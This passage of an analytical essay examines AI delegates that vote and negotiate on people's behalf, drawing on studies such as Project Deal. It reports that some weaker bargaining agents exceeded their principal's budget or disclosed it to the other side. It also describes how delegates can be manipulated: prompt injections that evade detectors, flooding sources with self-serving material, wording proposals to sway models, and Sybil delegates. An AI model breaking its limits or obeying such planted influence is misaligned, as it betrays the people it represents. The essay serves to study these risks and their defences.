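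The detector raised no false alarms, but it might on other subjects. Its rules forbid participants to mention AI, which is harmless in a discussion of the minimum wage. On Habermolt, where some deliberations are about AI policy, the same rules could lead it to delete sincere opinions.

The detector's success against attacks may not last. The study used only 40 attack texts, all in ordinary language. Attackers who know which detector a platform uses can also revise a text until it passes, which Gudiño-Rosero regards as an inherent limit of detection. This is a good reason to work on how the model counts opinions, which helps even when nobody is attacking.

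### Controlling what delegates can find

Information can also mislead delegates without containing any instructions. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models for voting advice during Japan's 2026 Lower House election, using 36,300 invented voter profiles. When a profile expressed left-wing views, all five tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions. For example, adding opposition to amending the constitution made the recommendation 37 to 98 percentage points more likely, depending on the model.

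Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources the models could access. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while major Japanese news outlets block them, and the models often misidentified the party's newspaper as independent journalism. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the two versions of Grok recommended the party to left-wing profiles most strongly even though they cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source.

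The party benefited without attacking anything, but others could seek the same advantage on purpose. In a post on contested shareholder votes, Ervine (2026) asks whether companies and activists should issue more press releases to "flood the zone" with material that AI systems find credible.

One defence is to restrict all delegates to the same package of documents, with arguments from each side. Colorado's official voter guide could serve as the package. An attacker would then have to get false material into the package, where opponents could find it and object. But whoever compiles the package gains a great deal of influence, and delegates can't use independent reporting that it leaves out.

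Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes plans for an "information access audit", which would look for recommendations distorted by what a model can read. It also describes a prototype in which three agents work in sealed environments and commit to their answers before seeing one another's. This prevents them from copying each other, but it does not help if someone has tampered with a source they all use, a problem the researchers have not solved.

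### Proposals written for machine readers

A campaign can also word its proposal to suit the models that will read it. Politicians have always chosen words to appeal to voters, but they can't privately test 1,000 drafts on the whole electorate. If many delegates run on a few public models, a campaign can do almost that. Hall imagines a 2028 California housing measure whose drafters test every phrase on the major models and even word the opposing arguments so that the models will discount them.

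Suppose 100,000 delegates vote on a proposal and 40,000 of them run on the same model. A phrase that moves 5% of those 40,000 from no to yes shifts 2,000 votes and changes the margin by 4,000. A campaign using this phrase needs to know how the model responds, but nothing about the principals.

Models already differ in ways that a campaign could use. In a test Ervine reports, Claude often gave weight to the experience of directors nominated by activists, while Gemini was more open to management's wish to avoid disruption at critical moments. But the same model sometimes answered the same query differently, which would make it harder to target. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) advises companies and activists to prepare for AI readers and warns that AI voting may reward tactics "optimized for model consumption".

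Voting advice websites are open to a similar tactic. Smartvote, the main one in Switzerland, matches voters with parties and candidates that gave similar answers to a questionnaire. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two national elections and found that subtle changes to a party's or candidate's answers could increase how often the site recommended them by 248%. A party recommended to 5% of users would then be recommended to about 17%. Choosing favourable questions could have an even larger effect, but only the site's operator can do that.

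Hall wants delegates to warn their principals when small changes in wording would reverse a vote. A delegate could have several models restate a proposal in plain language, vote on each version, and ask its principal if the votes differ. For Kellee Morris, the Colorado voter, one version of Proposition 132 might stress the danger of fentanyl and another the loss of judges' discretion. Different votes would reveal the doubt that her summer interview missed, but they would not prove that anyone had manipulated the text.

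This check multiplies the reading a delegate has to do and produces more questions for principals who wanted to save time. A restatement can also leave out a legal detail that should decide the vote. If the models that write the restatements are public, campaigns can test their drafts on those models too.

### Several delegates for one person

If a group opposes a policy by three to two, one supporter can secretly send two extra delegates and change the result to four to three in favour. A prompt injection detector would not catch this, because each extra opinion could look like an honest one.

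Event Horizon, a project that builds AI agents for voters in the Arbitrum DAO, said it was reviewing suspected abuse of this kind, known as Sybil behaviour. In the same post, it argued that 1,000 agents that are each 95% accurate are clearly better than ten people voting for themselves. That argument depends on the agents representing 1,000 different people, because their accuracy hardly matters if one person controls 900 of them.

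The main defence is the proof of one delegate per person already described for DAOs. Its identity check excludes people without the right documents, and it doesn't stop fake people from operating outside the vote. Ruhr University Bochum's *AI “swarms” could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy* summarises researchers' warning that fleets of AI personas could join online communities and make it appear that the public agrees. These personas could influence a vote without casting one if real people's delegates read their posts and mistook them for public opinion.

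### Exaggerating through one's own delegate

Principals themselves can distort the result. Of the three club members who want to change the monthly fee, Ana wants to raise it by $2, Ben wants to lower it by $1 and Carl wants to raise it by $1. If their delegates report these figures and the club takes the average, the fee rises by 67 cents. If Ana has her delegate ask for a rise of $6 instead, the average becomes $2, which is the rise she wants.

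Taking the median instead, as Feffer and colleagues considered for driverless cars, removes this incentive. The fee rises by $1 whether Ana's delegate asks for $2 or $6, and Ben gains nothing by asking for a bigger cut. However, the median doesn't reflect how much people care. If a $1 rise would force Ben to leave the club, his delegate's objection would still count no more than a mild one.

Similarly, the counting step in Gudiño-Rosero's defence records each opinion only as for, against or unclear, so an angry opinion counts no more than a mild one. It still rewards one kind of exaggeration. If two people are in favour, two are against and one is unsure, the group's statement should be ambiguous, but the unsure person can decide the result by claiming a firm view. A delegate instructed to avoid hedging might make that claim without the person asking it to.

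An organization could also inspect what principals tell their delegates, but this would reduce their privacy, and it might not be able to tell which instructions were cheating. If the model's default biases Ana's delegate towards no change, she may have to overstate her wish to get it to ask for the $2 she wants. The delegate would then represent her more faithfully, but an inspector would see only that she had exaggerated.

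## Bargaining between delegates of unequal quality

Equal votes limit how much anyone can gain from having a better delegate. The best delegate casts one vote the way its principal would want, and a mediocre one will often cast the same vote. Skill has a more direct effect in negotiation. If a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80, any price in between leaves both better off, and the more skilful delegate can win most of the $40 difference for its principal.

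Averaging falls between the two. Ana wants to raise the club's monthly fee by $2 and Ben wants to cut it by $1, so in person they would agree on a rise of 50 cents. In Chen and colleagues' formula, λ is the weight a delegate gives to its principal's view instead of the model's default, which here is no change. If Ana's delegate has a λ of 0.9 and Ben's has a λ of 0.3, hers asks for a rise of $1.80, his asks for a cut of 30 cents, and the fee goes up by 75 cents.

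| λ for Ana | λ for Ben | Change in the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Both in person | Both in person | +$0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +$0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | +$0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −$0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +$0.15 |

Swapping the two delegates turns a rise of 75 cents into a cut of 15 cents, even though neither member's view changes anywhere in the table. In a vote on whether to raise the fee at all, having the worse delegate wouldn't hurt Ben, because it would still favour a cut and vote no. But if the model's default were a rise of $1, his delegate would favour a rise of 40 cents and vote yes.

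### Project Deal

The best evidence from real trades comes from *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It describes a week-long market in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without consulting anyone.

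In the version of the market that counted, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent had judged his taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he probably wouldn't have done himself.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, for research only. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees did not know that the models differed.

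Employees represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. In the version that counted, employees made between five and six deals on average. At that rate, having Haiku instead of Opus would have cost someone roughly $14.

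After the trading, employees saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four versions. They rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

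With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 could be chance or a modest preference for Opus, so some of them may have noticed a slight difference. But they could compare the results of several negotiations over the same goods, which customers in a real market could not do. A customer who sees only the $38 has no reason to suspect that $65 was possible.

The price differences may overstate the effect of bargaining skill if Opus was also better at finding promising deals. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they were trading with colleagues. Real markets would probably be less friendly, and Anthropic expects some participants in them to try to manipulate other people's agents.

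### Strength and bargaining power

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared more models, though in simulations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, nine models bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. In the baseline negotiations, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, played both sides. The price rose by about 1–2% when a weaker model replaced it as the buyer, and fell by 7–14% when a weaker model replaced it as the seller.

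The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect the most expensive items, presumably houses. Sellers also appear to lose more from a weak agent than buyers do, whereas in Project Deal the effects on sellers and buyers were about equal.

Some of the weaker agents also broke explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. When the budget was higher than the retail price, several models revealed the budget to the seller's agent and ended up paying more than retail. In the game between Ana and Ben, telling a delegate more always brings it closer to its principal, but in a negotiation the delegate can also reveal what it was told to the other side.

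These models were already old or small by the standards of 2026. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, most of them newer, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did.

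However, a stronger model did not always win a larger share of the gains. It did when both models came from OpenAI. Against a seller using GPT-5.2, a buyer also using GPT-5.2 got 37.9%, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But when models from different companies met, the company predicted the result better than the model's general ability did. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, the lowest share of any seller in these pairings.

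Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its finding that the stronger model gets better prices may not hold where delegates from several companies meet. A principal also can't simply choose the model with the best scores on general tests, because a model that writes excellent code may concede too easily on price.

The strongest influence on how the gains were divided was how much the agents' instructions said each side would lose from delay. This mattered more than the model's ability or its maker, and Liang and Xu credit it with 90% of the variation that their experimental design explains. In their experiment, both agents knew these figures. A principal in a hurry could still tell a delegate to bargain as if there were plenty of time, and how well people choose such instructions may matter as much as which model they use.

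### Unequal instructions to the same model

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested this by having agents bargain over a used Toyota. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants wrote instructions for both a buyer's and a seller's agent and could try them out in simulations as often as they liked. They earned more when their agents won more of the $4,000, so everyone had the same goal.

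The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about who had written their instructions. The content of the instructions explained about 63%, and using better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write effective instructions "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

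Further evidence comes from an international competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), in which participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report that it involved 286 people and 182,812 negotiations, and that the participants' prompting strategies strongly influenced the results.

Project Deal seems to contradict this. Employees who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better results than those who asked for a friendly approach. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had given higher asking prices in their interviews.

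One possible explanation is that Project Deal's participants never had to write a strategy. Claude asked them what they wanted, and their answers became the agents' instructions. Such an interview could narrow the gap between people who are good at instructing a model and people who are not. Similarly, in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the instructions Claude wrote predicted people's choices better than the ones they wrote themselves. Project Deal was also much smaller and only compared aggressive instructions with all the others, so it could easily have missed subtler differences.

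### Millions of small bargains

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that delegates bargain over much more than second-hand goods. He imagines millions of agents continually negotiating over the harms and benefits that people cause each other, such as noise, traffic and fumes. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

The proposal rests on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a delivery truck saves $3 by using a residential street, where its fumes do harm that the residents value at $4.50. If the residents have a right to clean air, the truck would have to pay them at least $4.50 to use the street, which is more than it saves. If the truck has a right to use the street, the residents can pay it between $3 and $4.50 to stay away. The legal right determines who would have to pay, but the truck avoids the street either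 way because the harm is greater than the saving.

In practice, nobody makes this deal, because finding the residents, agreeing on a price and collecting the money would take far more than $4.50 worth of effort. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs. Krier argues that they have long been the main justification for blanket rules, and that agents could remove most of them. An agent representing a child with asthma could quote diesel trucks a high price to enter the street and charge nothing to a neighbour on the way to hospital. Obadia (2026) describes a similar future in a programme thesis for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder.

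In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make searching and contracting cheaper, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to understand. For example, if offers cost nothing to make, an agent may receive thousands that nobody intends to honour. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

Even if offers cost nothing, people may hold out for more. Krier gives the example of a developer who needs every nearby homeowner's consent to put up an ugly building, where any one of them could demand an absurd sum. He suggests that the homeowners pool their agents. Each would privately report the lowest payment they would accept, and the software would make the developer a single offer at a common price. He argues that honesty is then the best strategy, since asking for too much risks losing the deal.

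That is not always true when the reports determine the price. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000, and the developer would pay up to $250,000 in total. If all three report honestly, the common price has to be $50,000 each, or $150,000 in total. If the third reports $70,000 instead, the developer still accepts, and all three get $20,000 more. If the third reports $90,000, the total would be $270,000 and the deal would fail. A delegate that can estimate the developer's limit therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and a better delegate will estimate it more accurately.

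As a further safeguard, Krier proposes charging people a recurring fee in proportion to the price they claim. The third homeowner would then have to weigh the extra $20,000 against a higher fee. But a homeowner who is genuinely attached to the neighbourhood, and claims a high price for that reason, would pay the higher fee too.

### Unequal wealth and unequal agents

Coase's argument works best when the sums are small compared with what people own. Suppose the truck's owner would save $10 a day by using the street, where a poor family lives with a child who has asthma. The family would not accept the fumes for less than $15 a day but can spare only $5. If the family has the right to clean air, the owner must pay at least $15, so the truck stays away. If the owner has the right to use the street, the family can't offer the $10 it would take to stop the truck. Whether the truck uses the street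 therefore depends on who starts with the right.

Krier acknowledges this and gives the similar example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash. He treats the initial allocation of rights as a constitutional choice that existing law and democratic politics should settle. Agents may make that choice more important, because it would affect many small daily conflicts that nobody now bargains over.

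Krier also suggests that negotiations over commercial matters should depend on what people are willing to pay, while in matters of community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, each person's agent should have an equal vote. The equal vote would protect poorer residents, but Krier has the agents settle the dispute over the developer's ugly building by price, even though it is plainly a matter of neighbourhood character. Whoever classifies a dispute as a commercial matter or one of community values would often decide who wins.

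Unequal agents would cause a problem even if everyone were equally rich. Suppose the residents own the right to clean air, a truck saves $3 by using their street, and its fumes do $1 of harm. Both sides gain at any fee between $1 and $3. A haulage company with a better agent might pay just over $1 each time, thousands of times a week, and each deal would look fair to the residents.

Krier expects the gap between agents to shrink as the technology gets cheaper, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is reassuring for tasks such as filling in a form, which an agent only has to do adequately. In a negotiation, however, the result depends on how an agent compares with the other side's, so a cheap agent that improves every year may still get a poor deal if its opponent improves as fast.

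Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run in *Agentic Inequality*. The number of agents matters in bargaining because someone with 50 agents can seek offers from 50 sellers at once. Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to become widely available, but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal. People with fewer alternatives may also rely more on their agents, so the same fault would harm them more.

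They also think agents could reduce inequality, for instance by giving ordinary people help that now requires an expensive professional. A tenant with a mediocre agent may do better against a landlord's lawyer than a tenant with no help. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) likewise leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than present inequalities, and suggests that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users.

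### Remedies

Giving everyone the same public model would be the most direct way to remove differences like the one between Opus and Haiku, but two copies of one model do not necessarily divide the gains equally. When Liang and Xu had models negotiate with themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. If landlords and tenants all used the same model, it could favour landlords in every negotiation.

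Giving everyone the same public model would not make their instructions equally good. Someone could pay for a better private model to write theirs, and this would be hard to prevent. Sharp and colleagues warn that a single government provider could also weaken competition and leave people dependent on it.

A guaranteed minimum quality would interfere less. Krier compares it to public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He suggests vouchers or computing credits, with more support for decisions about health care or democracy than for disputes over parking. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if other people have better ones.

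A minimum standard would do most to prevent outright failures. A few lines of ordinary software can stop a delegate from exceeding a budget or signing a contract that loses money, and Liang and Xu consider such a check essential for weaker models. But it could not ensure a fair share of the gains. The broken bike sold for $38, and checking whether the deal was acceptable would not have revealed that the owner had missed out on $27.

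Disclosure could help, since the weaker side often can't see what it is losing. A useful disclosure would tell a principal how the delegate performs as a buyer and as a seller against the agents it is likely to meet. The model's name or general ability would not be enough, because bargaining results also depend on the opponent and on which side the model takes. A market could also rerun a sample of negotiations with a different model, as Anthropic did, and show people the difference.

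Telling the other side that a buyer has a weak delegate is riskier, because the seller's agent could use that information to press the buyer harder. Some researchers propose credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* doubts that the problem has an easy solution. Matching would suit a furniture sale between neighbours, but it would not help someone who needs to buy from a large company unless the company had to use a weaker agent for that customer.

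Another option is to make outcomes depend less on the delegates' skill. If a market sets one price for everyone, a buyer with a poor delegate pays the same as a buyer with an excellent one. Residents who bargain together through one agent also get the same terms, and Krier imagines 10,000 people forming such a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly. They would still need an aggregation rule to decide what to ask for, and the coalition might sell consent on behalf of members who would never accept the pollution.

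Some matters may have to stay outside bargaining. Krier wants the state to prohibit anything that could cause a catastrophe, such as making a dangerous pathogen, no matter what anyone would pay to do it. Votes may also need to be excluded. One delegate could offer to support a new park if another supports a road, as legislators often do. Such trades can help people who care about different things, but a weak delegate might give up its principal's vote on an important question for support on a trivial one. The two principals would still have equal votes, but this equality would no longer protect the one with the worse delegate.

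## What happens to errors among billions of delegates

Event Horizon's case for 1,000 AI agents over ten human voters assumes that most of the agents' mistakes cancel out. That is true of mistakes that delegates make independently, but not of mistakes they share.

An independent error affects one delegate, for example when it misreads an answer in its principal's interview. A shared error affects many delegates in the same direction, for example when the model's prior favours one side. If a platform averages the reports of N delegates, the shared error stays the same size, but the typical effect of independent errors on the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it is a tenth as large with 100 times as many delegates.

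If each delegate's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two delegates have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

As N grows, the variance of the delegates' average error approaches σ²ρ, the same as for 1/ρ independent delegates. With a correlation of 0.01, the average of a billion delegates is no more accurate than the average of 100 independent ones.

### A vote with 52% in favour

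Suppose 52% of principals support a proposal, and delegates vote correctly 77% of the time, about as often as the best model did with the Brazilian voters. Supporters' delegates correctly cast yes votes equal to 40% of the total (0.52 × 0.77), and opponents' delegates mistakenly add another 11% (0.48 × 0.23). The proposal still passes with about 51% of the vote.

Now suppose the delegates represent 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents correctly. Their overall accuracy is still about 75%, but measured support is 46% (0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20), so the proposal fails. The table shows how often it would pass if the delegates' mistakes were otherwise independent, counting a tie as half a pass.

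| Delegates | Typical random error | Passes if accuracy is 77% for both sides | Passes if accuracy is 70% for supporters, 80% for opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 60% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 79% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 99.5% | Almost never |
| 1 billion | 0.001 points | Almost always | Almost never |

Adding delegates makes the result more certain in both cases, but in one of them the result is wrong. A much smaller gap in accuracy between supporters and opponents would also reverse this vote. If delegates are right for 77% of opponents, the proposal fails once they are right for fewer than 75% of supporters. Park and colleagues found a gap of 5.2 points between the best and worst predicted ideological groups, even with interviews and surveys.

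Such a gap can arise when one answer is more respectable than the other. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites research in which simulated respondents did worst on socially sensitive topics, because the models shifted towards socially desirable answers. Delegates with the same tendency would more often misreport the views of people who favour the less respectable answer.

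### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using models from several companies would help if the models made different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

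Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might have chosen them too. But a shared mistake does the same damage to a vote whatever its cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less often than the best single model (90.5%), even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

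In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates the models' similarity, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

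These tests had correct answers, whereas a delegate has to predict a particular person's choice. Delegates with good information about the people they represent might therefore share fewer errors. On Habermolt, though, the agents that users ran themselves presumably used various models, yet their opinions were about as alike as those from the platform's own model.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a further difficulty, which Boelaert and colleagues call "machine bias". Simulated answers to a question tend to vary too little and to be strongly biased in one direction, which changes unpredictably from topic to topic. An election office therefore could not use the bias it measured in a vote on taxes to correct a vote on drugs.

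### Voting rules that limit the damage

The Borda count can withstand many prediction errors, but the proof by Kahng and colleagues assumes that the errors are independent. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested other rules with the errors that language models make.

In the 363 emulated elections, six language models received descriptions of voters and filled in ballots for them. The elections differed in model, ballot format, voter description and voting rule, and they drew on three sets of voters. One set comes from surveys of the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The other two come from Aarau, a Swiss city whose residents decided in 2023 how to spend part of the public budget. The first Aarau set consists of 3,314 people who chose among five hypothetical projects in a survey, and the second of 505 people who cast real votes on 33 projects.

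The researchers compared ballots two options at a time to see how many of a person's preferences the AI ballot reproduced. It reproduced 84.5% in the US elections, 28% when there were five projects to choose from, and less than 6% when there were 33. The winning projects matched more closely under two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule, where those chosen with AI ballots matched those chosen with human ballots by 69.9% on average. The researchers report that this is 31.6% higher than under the usual greedy rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

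An invented example shows why equal shares is less sensitive to errors. A town has $100,000 for 100 voters. A library extension and a sports hall cost $60,000 each, and 52 people vote for the library and 48 for the hall. The greedy rule funds the library, but if delegates misreport three of its supporters as supporters of the hall, the hall gets the money. Equal shares gives each voter $1,000 to spend on projects they support. The library's supporters have only $52,000 between them and the hall's have less, so neither building can be funded. A $10,000 playground with 20 supporters needs only ten supporters' money, so it could still be funded if the delegates missed half of them.

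Equal shares therefore funds more and cheaper projects, which makes the winners look more stable. When Majumdar and colleagues counted only as many winners under equal shares as the greedy rule chose, the advantage of equal shares fell to 22.8%. Some of this stability depends little on how well delegates predict votes. Even when 80% of voters were absent and had no delegates, 84% of the winners under equal shares stayed the same.

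In another test, delegates voted only on behalf of people likely to abstain. When the absentees were people with little interest in politics, delegates restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full result than when absentees were chosen at random. However, all 252 people in this test had voted and completed two surveys, and people who really stay at home may be harder to predict.

Proportional rules can't rescue the 52% vote. A town can divide its budget among many projects, but a yes-or-no proposal either passes or fails.

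### Correcting the total with a sample of people

An election office could find the error by asking a random sample of people to vote for themselves and comparing their votes with those of their delegates. Suppose it learns in this way that the delegates are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents. If p is the support that the delegates report, q₁ their accuracy for supporters and q₀ their accuracy for opponents, true support is

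(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1) = (0.46 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.52.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, published in 1978, to correct the scores that language models give to other models' answers. The total support that delegates report includes a fraction q₁ of the real supporters and, by mistake, a fraction 1 − q₀ of the opponents. The formula solves for the number of real supporters that would produce that total.

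The office has to estimate the two accuracy rates from the sample, and the formula magnifies any error in them. With 1,000 people in the sample, the corrected result has a margin of error of just over five points. If the office ignored the delegates and counted the 1,000 people's own votes, the margin would be about three points. The formula becomes even less reliable as the accuracy rates fall. At 55% and 50%, it would divide by 0.05, multiplying every error in the reported total by 20.

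The results of Lee and colleagues imply that, when a vote is evenly divided, the formula is more precise than the sample alone only if delegates are right at least 85% of the time for each side. None of the seven models they tested was accurate enough at judging which of two chatbot answers people preferred, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough on an easier test.

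A better method is prediction-powered inference, which corrects the total by the average error in the sample. If 52% of the sampled people vote yes but only 46% of their delegates do, the office adds six points to the total for all delegates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method gives more precise results than the accuracy formula. A refined version gives the delegates' total less weight when their predictions are poor.

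One advantage of the accuracy formula is that it still works if the sample has a different share of supporters from the population. Suppose 60% of the sample supports the proposal. The sample's delegates would report 50%, so prediction-powered inference would add ten points to the overall 46% and give 56%. The accuracy formula would still give 52%, as long as the two accuracy rates are the same in the sample and the population.

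### What delegates add to a sample

A random sample of about 2,400 people has a margin of error of two percentage points, whether it represents a large city or the whole world. If people can determine the total without delegates, the delegates add only extra precision.

In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) measure this as an increase in sample size. With enough predictions, a sample of n people is about as informative as a sample of n/(1 − R²) people without predictions, where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. When a vote is evenly divided and delegates have the same accuracy q for both sides, R² is (2q − 1)².

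| Delegates' accuracy | R² | What a sample of 1,000 people is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.09 | 1,100 people |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1,330 people |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1,960 people |
| 95% | 0.81 | 5,260 people |

A billion delegates with 75% accuracy would thus add as much precision as asking another 330 people. In real surveys, the gains have been smaller. Wei and Zhu predicted 83 opinions and health outcomes in two US surveys, using demographic data on more than three million people. In estimating averages, the best language models added as much precision as surveying 2.6–2.8% more people, while statistical models trained on survey answers added the equivalent of about 7–12% more.

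Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested four small language models on questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The simulated answers alone missed the true average by 35–86%, depending on the method. A correction based on 100 human answers reduced the error to about 5% or less, but the simulations were equivalent to at most 14 more human answers. When the researchers gave the simulated answers full weight, the result was less precise than the 100 human answers alone.

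Most of these predictions relied mainly on demographics, so personal delegates that had interviewed their principals should do better. Delegates could also help with a new question before anyone has collected data on it. In Wei and Zhu's study, GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 answers.

Delegates could be more useful for decisions that a national sample can't settle. A city with 500 neighbourhood budgets would need a separate sample for each. At 400 people per sample, that would be 200,000 participants, and some neighbourhoods would have to ask nearly everyone. The city could instead use delegates in all the neighbourhoods and check them against a sample in each. Wei and Zhu warn that good overall accuracy can hide poor predictions for a small group, so a sample that combined all the neighbourhoods could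 miss an error in one of them.

Unlike an estimate of the total, delegates can also bargain, comment on drafts and raise objections for individual people. However, correcting the total leaves the individual delegates' errors in place, so in the vote with 52% in favour, a billion delegates would still misrepresent about 250 million principals.

The correction also gives people in the sample far more influence than everyone else. One person in a sample of 1,000 can move the corrected total by a tenth of a percentage point, while one delegate among a billion can hardly move it. In effect, the random sample makes the decision, and people outside it may reasonably ask why they have a delegate.

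### People offline and poorly served languages

A count of delegates leaves out people who don't have one. Suppose a quarter of the world's adults are offline and 64% of them support a proposal, compared with 48% of those online. Overall support is 52%, but delegates that represented everyone online perfectly would still report a majority against it.

A sample can include people who are offline if interviewers telephone or visit them. But if the sample also leaves them out, comparing the sampled people with their delegates will reveal no error. Wei and Zhu stress that prediction-powered inference does not correct for people whom the survey fails to reach or who refuse to answer.

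People who are online may still have poor delegates if the models work badly in their language. This can reverse a vote even if the delegates favour neither side. Suppose half the voters speak a language that the models handle well, and 40% of them support the proposal. The other half speak a language that the models handle poorly, and 64% of them support it. Suppose also that delegates report both supporters' and opponents' views correctly 85% of the time in the first language and 60% in the second. They would then report 43% support in the first group and 53% in the second, or 48% overall, although true support is 52%. Random mistakes pull the second group's large majority towards an even split, so its views count for less.

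Most of the studies of digital twins had American participants. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a comparison covering 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which the models' predictions for individuals were better than chance but only modestly accurate. The models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions. A world vote would therefore need a separate accuracy check for each language and region, with enough people in each to detect a gap of a few points.

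### What it would cost

The cost of running the models depends mainly on how much the delegates read. Suppose 5 billion adults each have a delegate that takes part in 100 decisions a year. For each decision, it reads 20,000 tokens of notes and documents and writes 500. Prices vary greatly between models, so assume $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
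| Reading for one decision | 1 cent |
| Writing for one decision | 0.15 cents |
| One delegate for a year | $1.15 |
| 5 billion delegates for a year | $5.75 billion |

If the model cost ten times as much, the total would be $57.5 billion. Costs would also differ between languages, because models split text in some languages into more tokens than the same text in English. A delegate that needed three times as many tokens would cost $3.45 a year, and its principal might live in one of the countries where people can least afford it.

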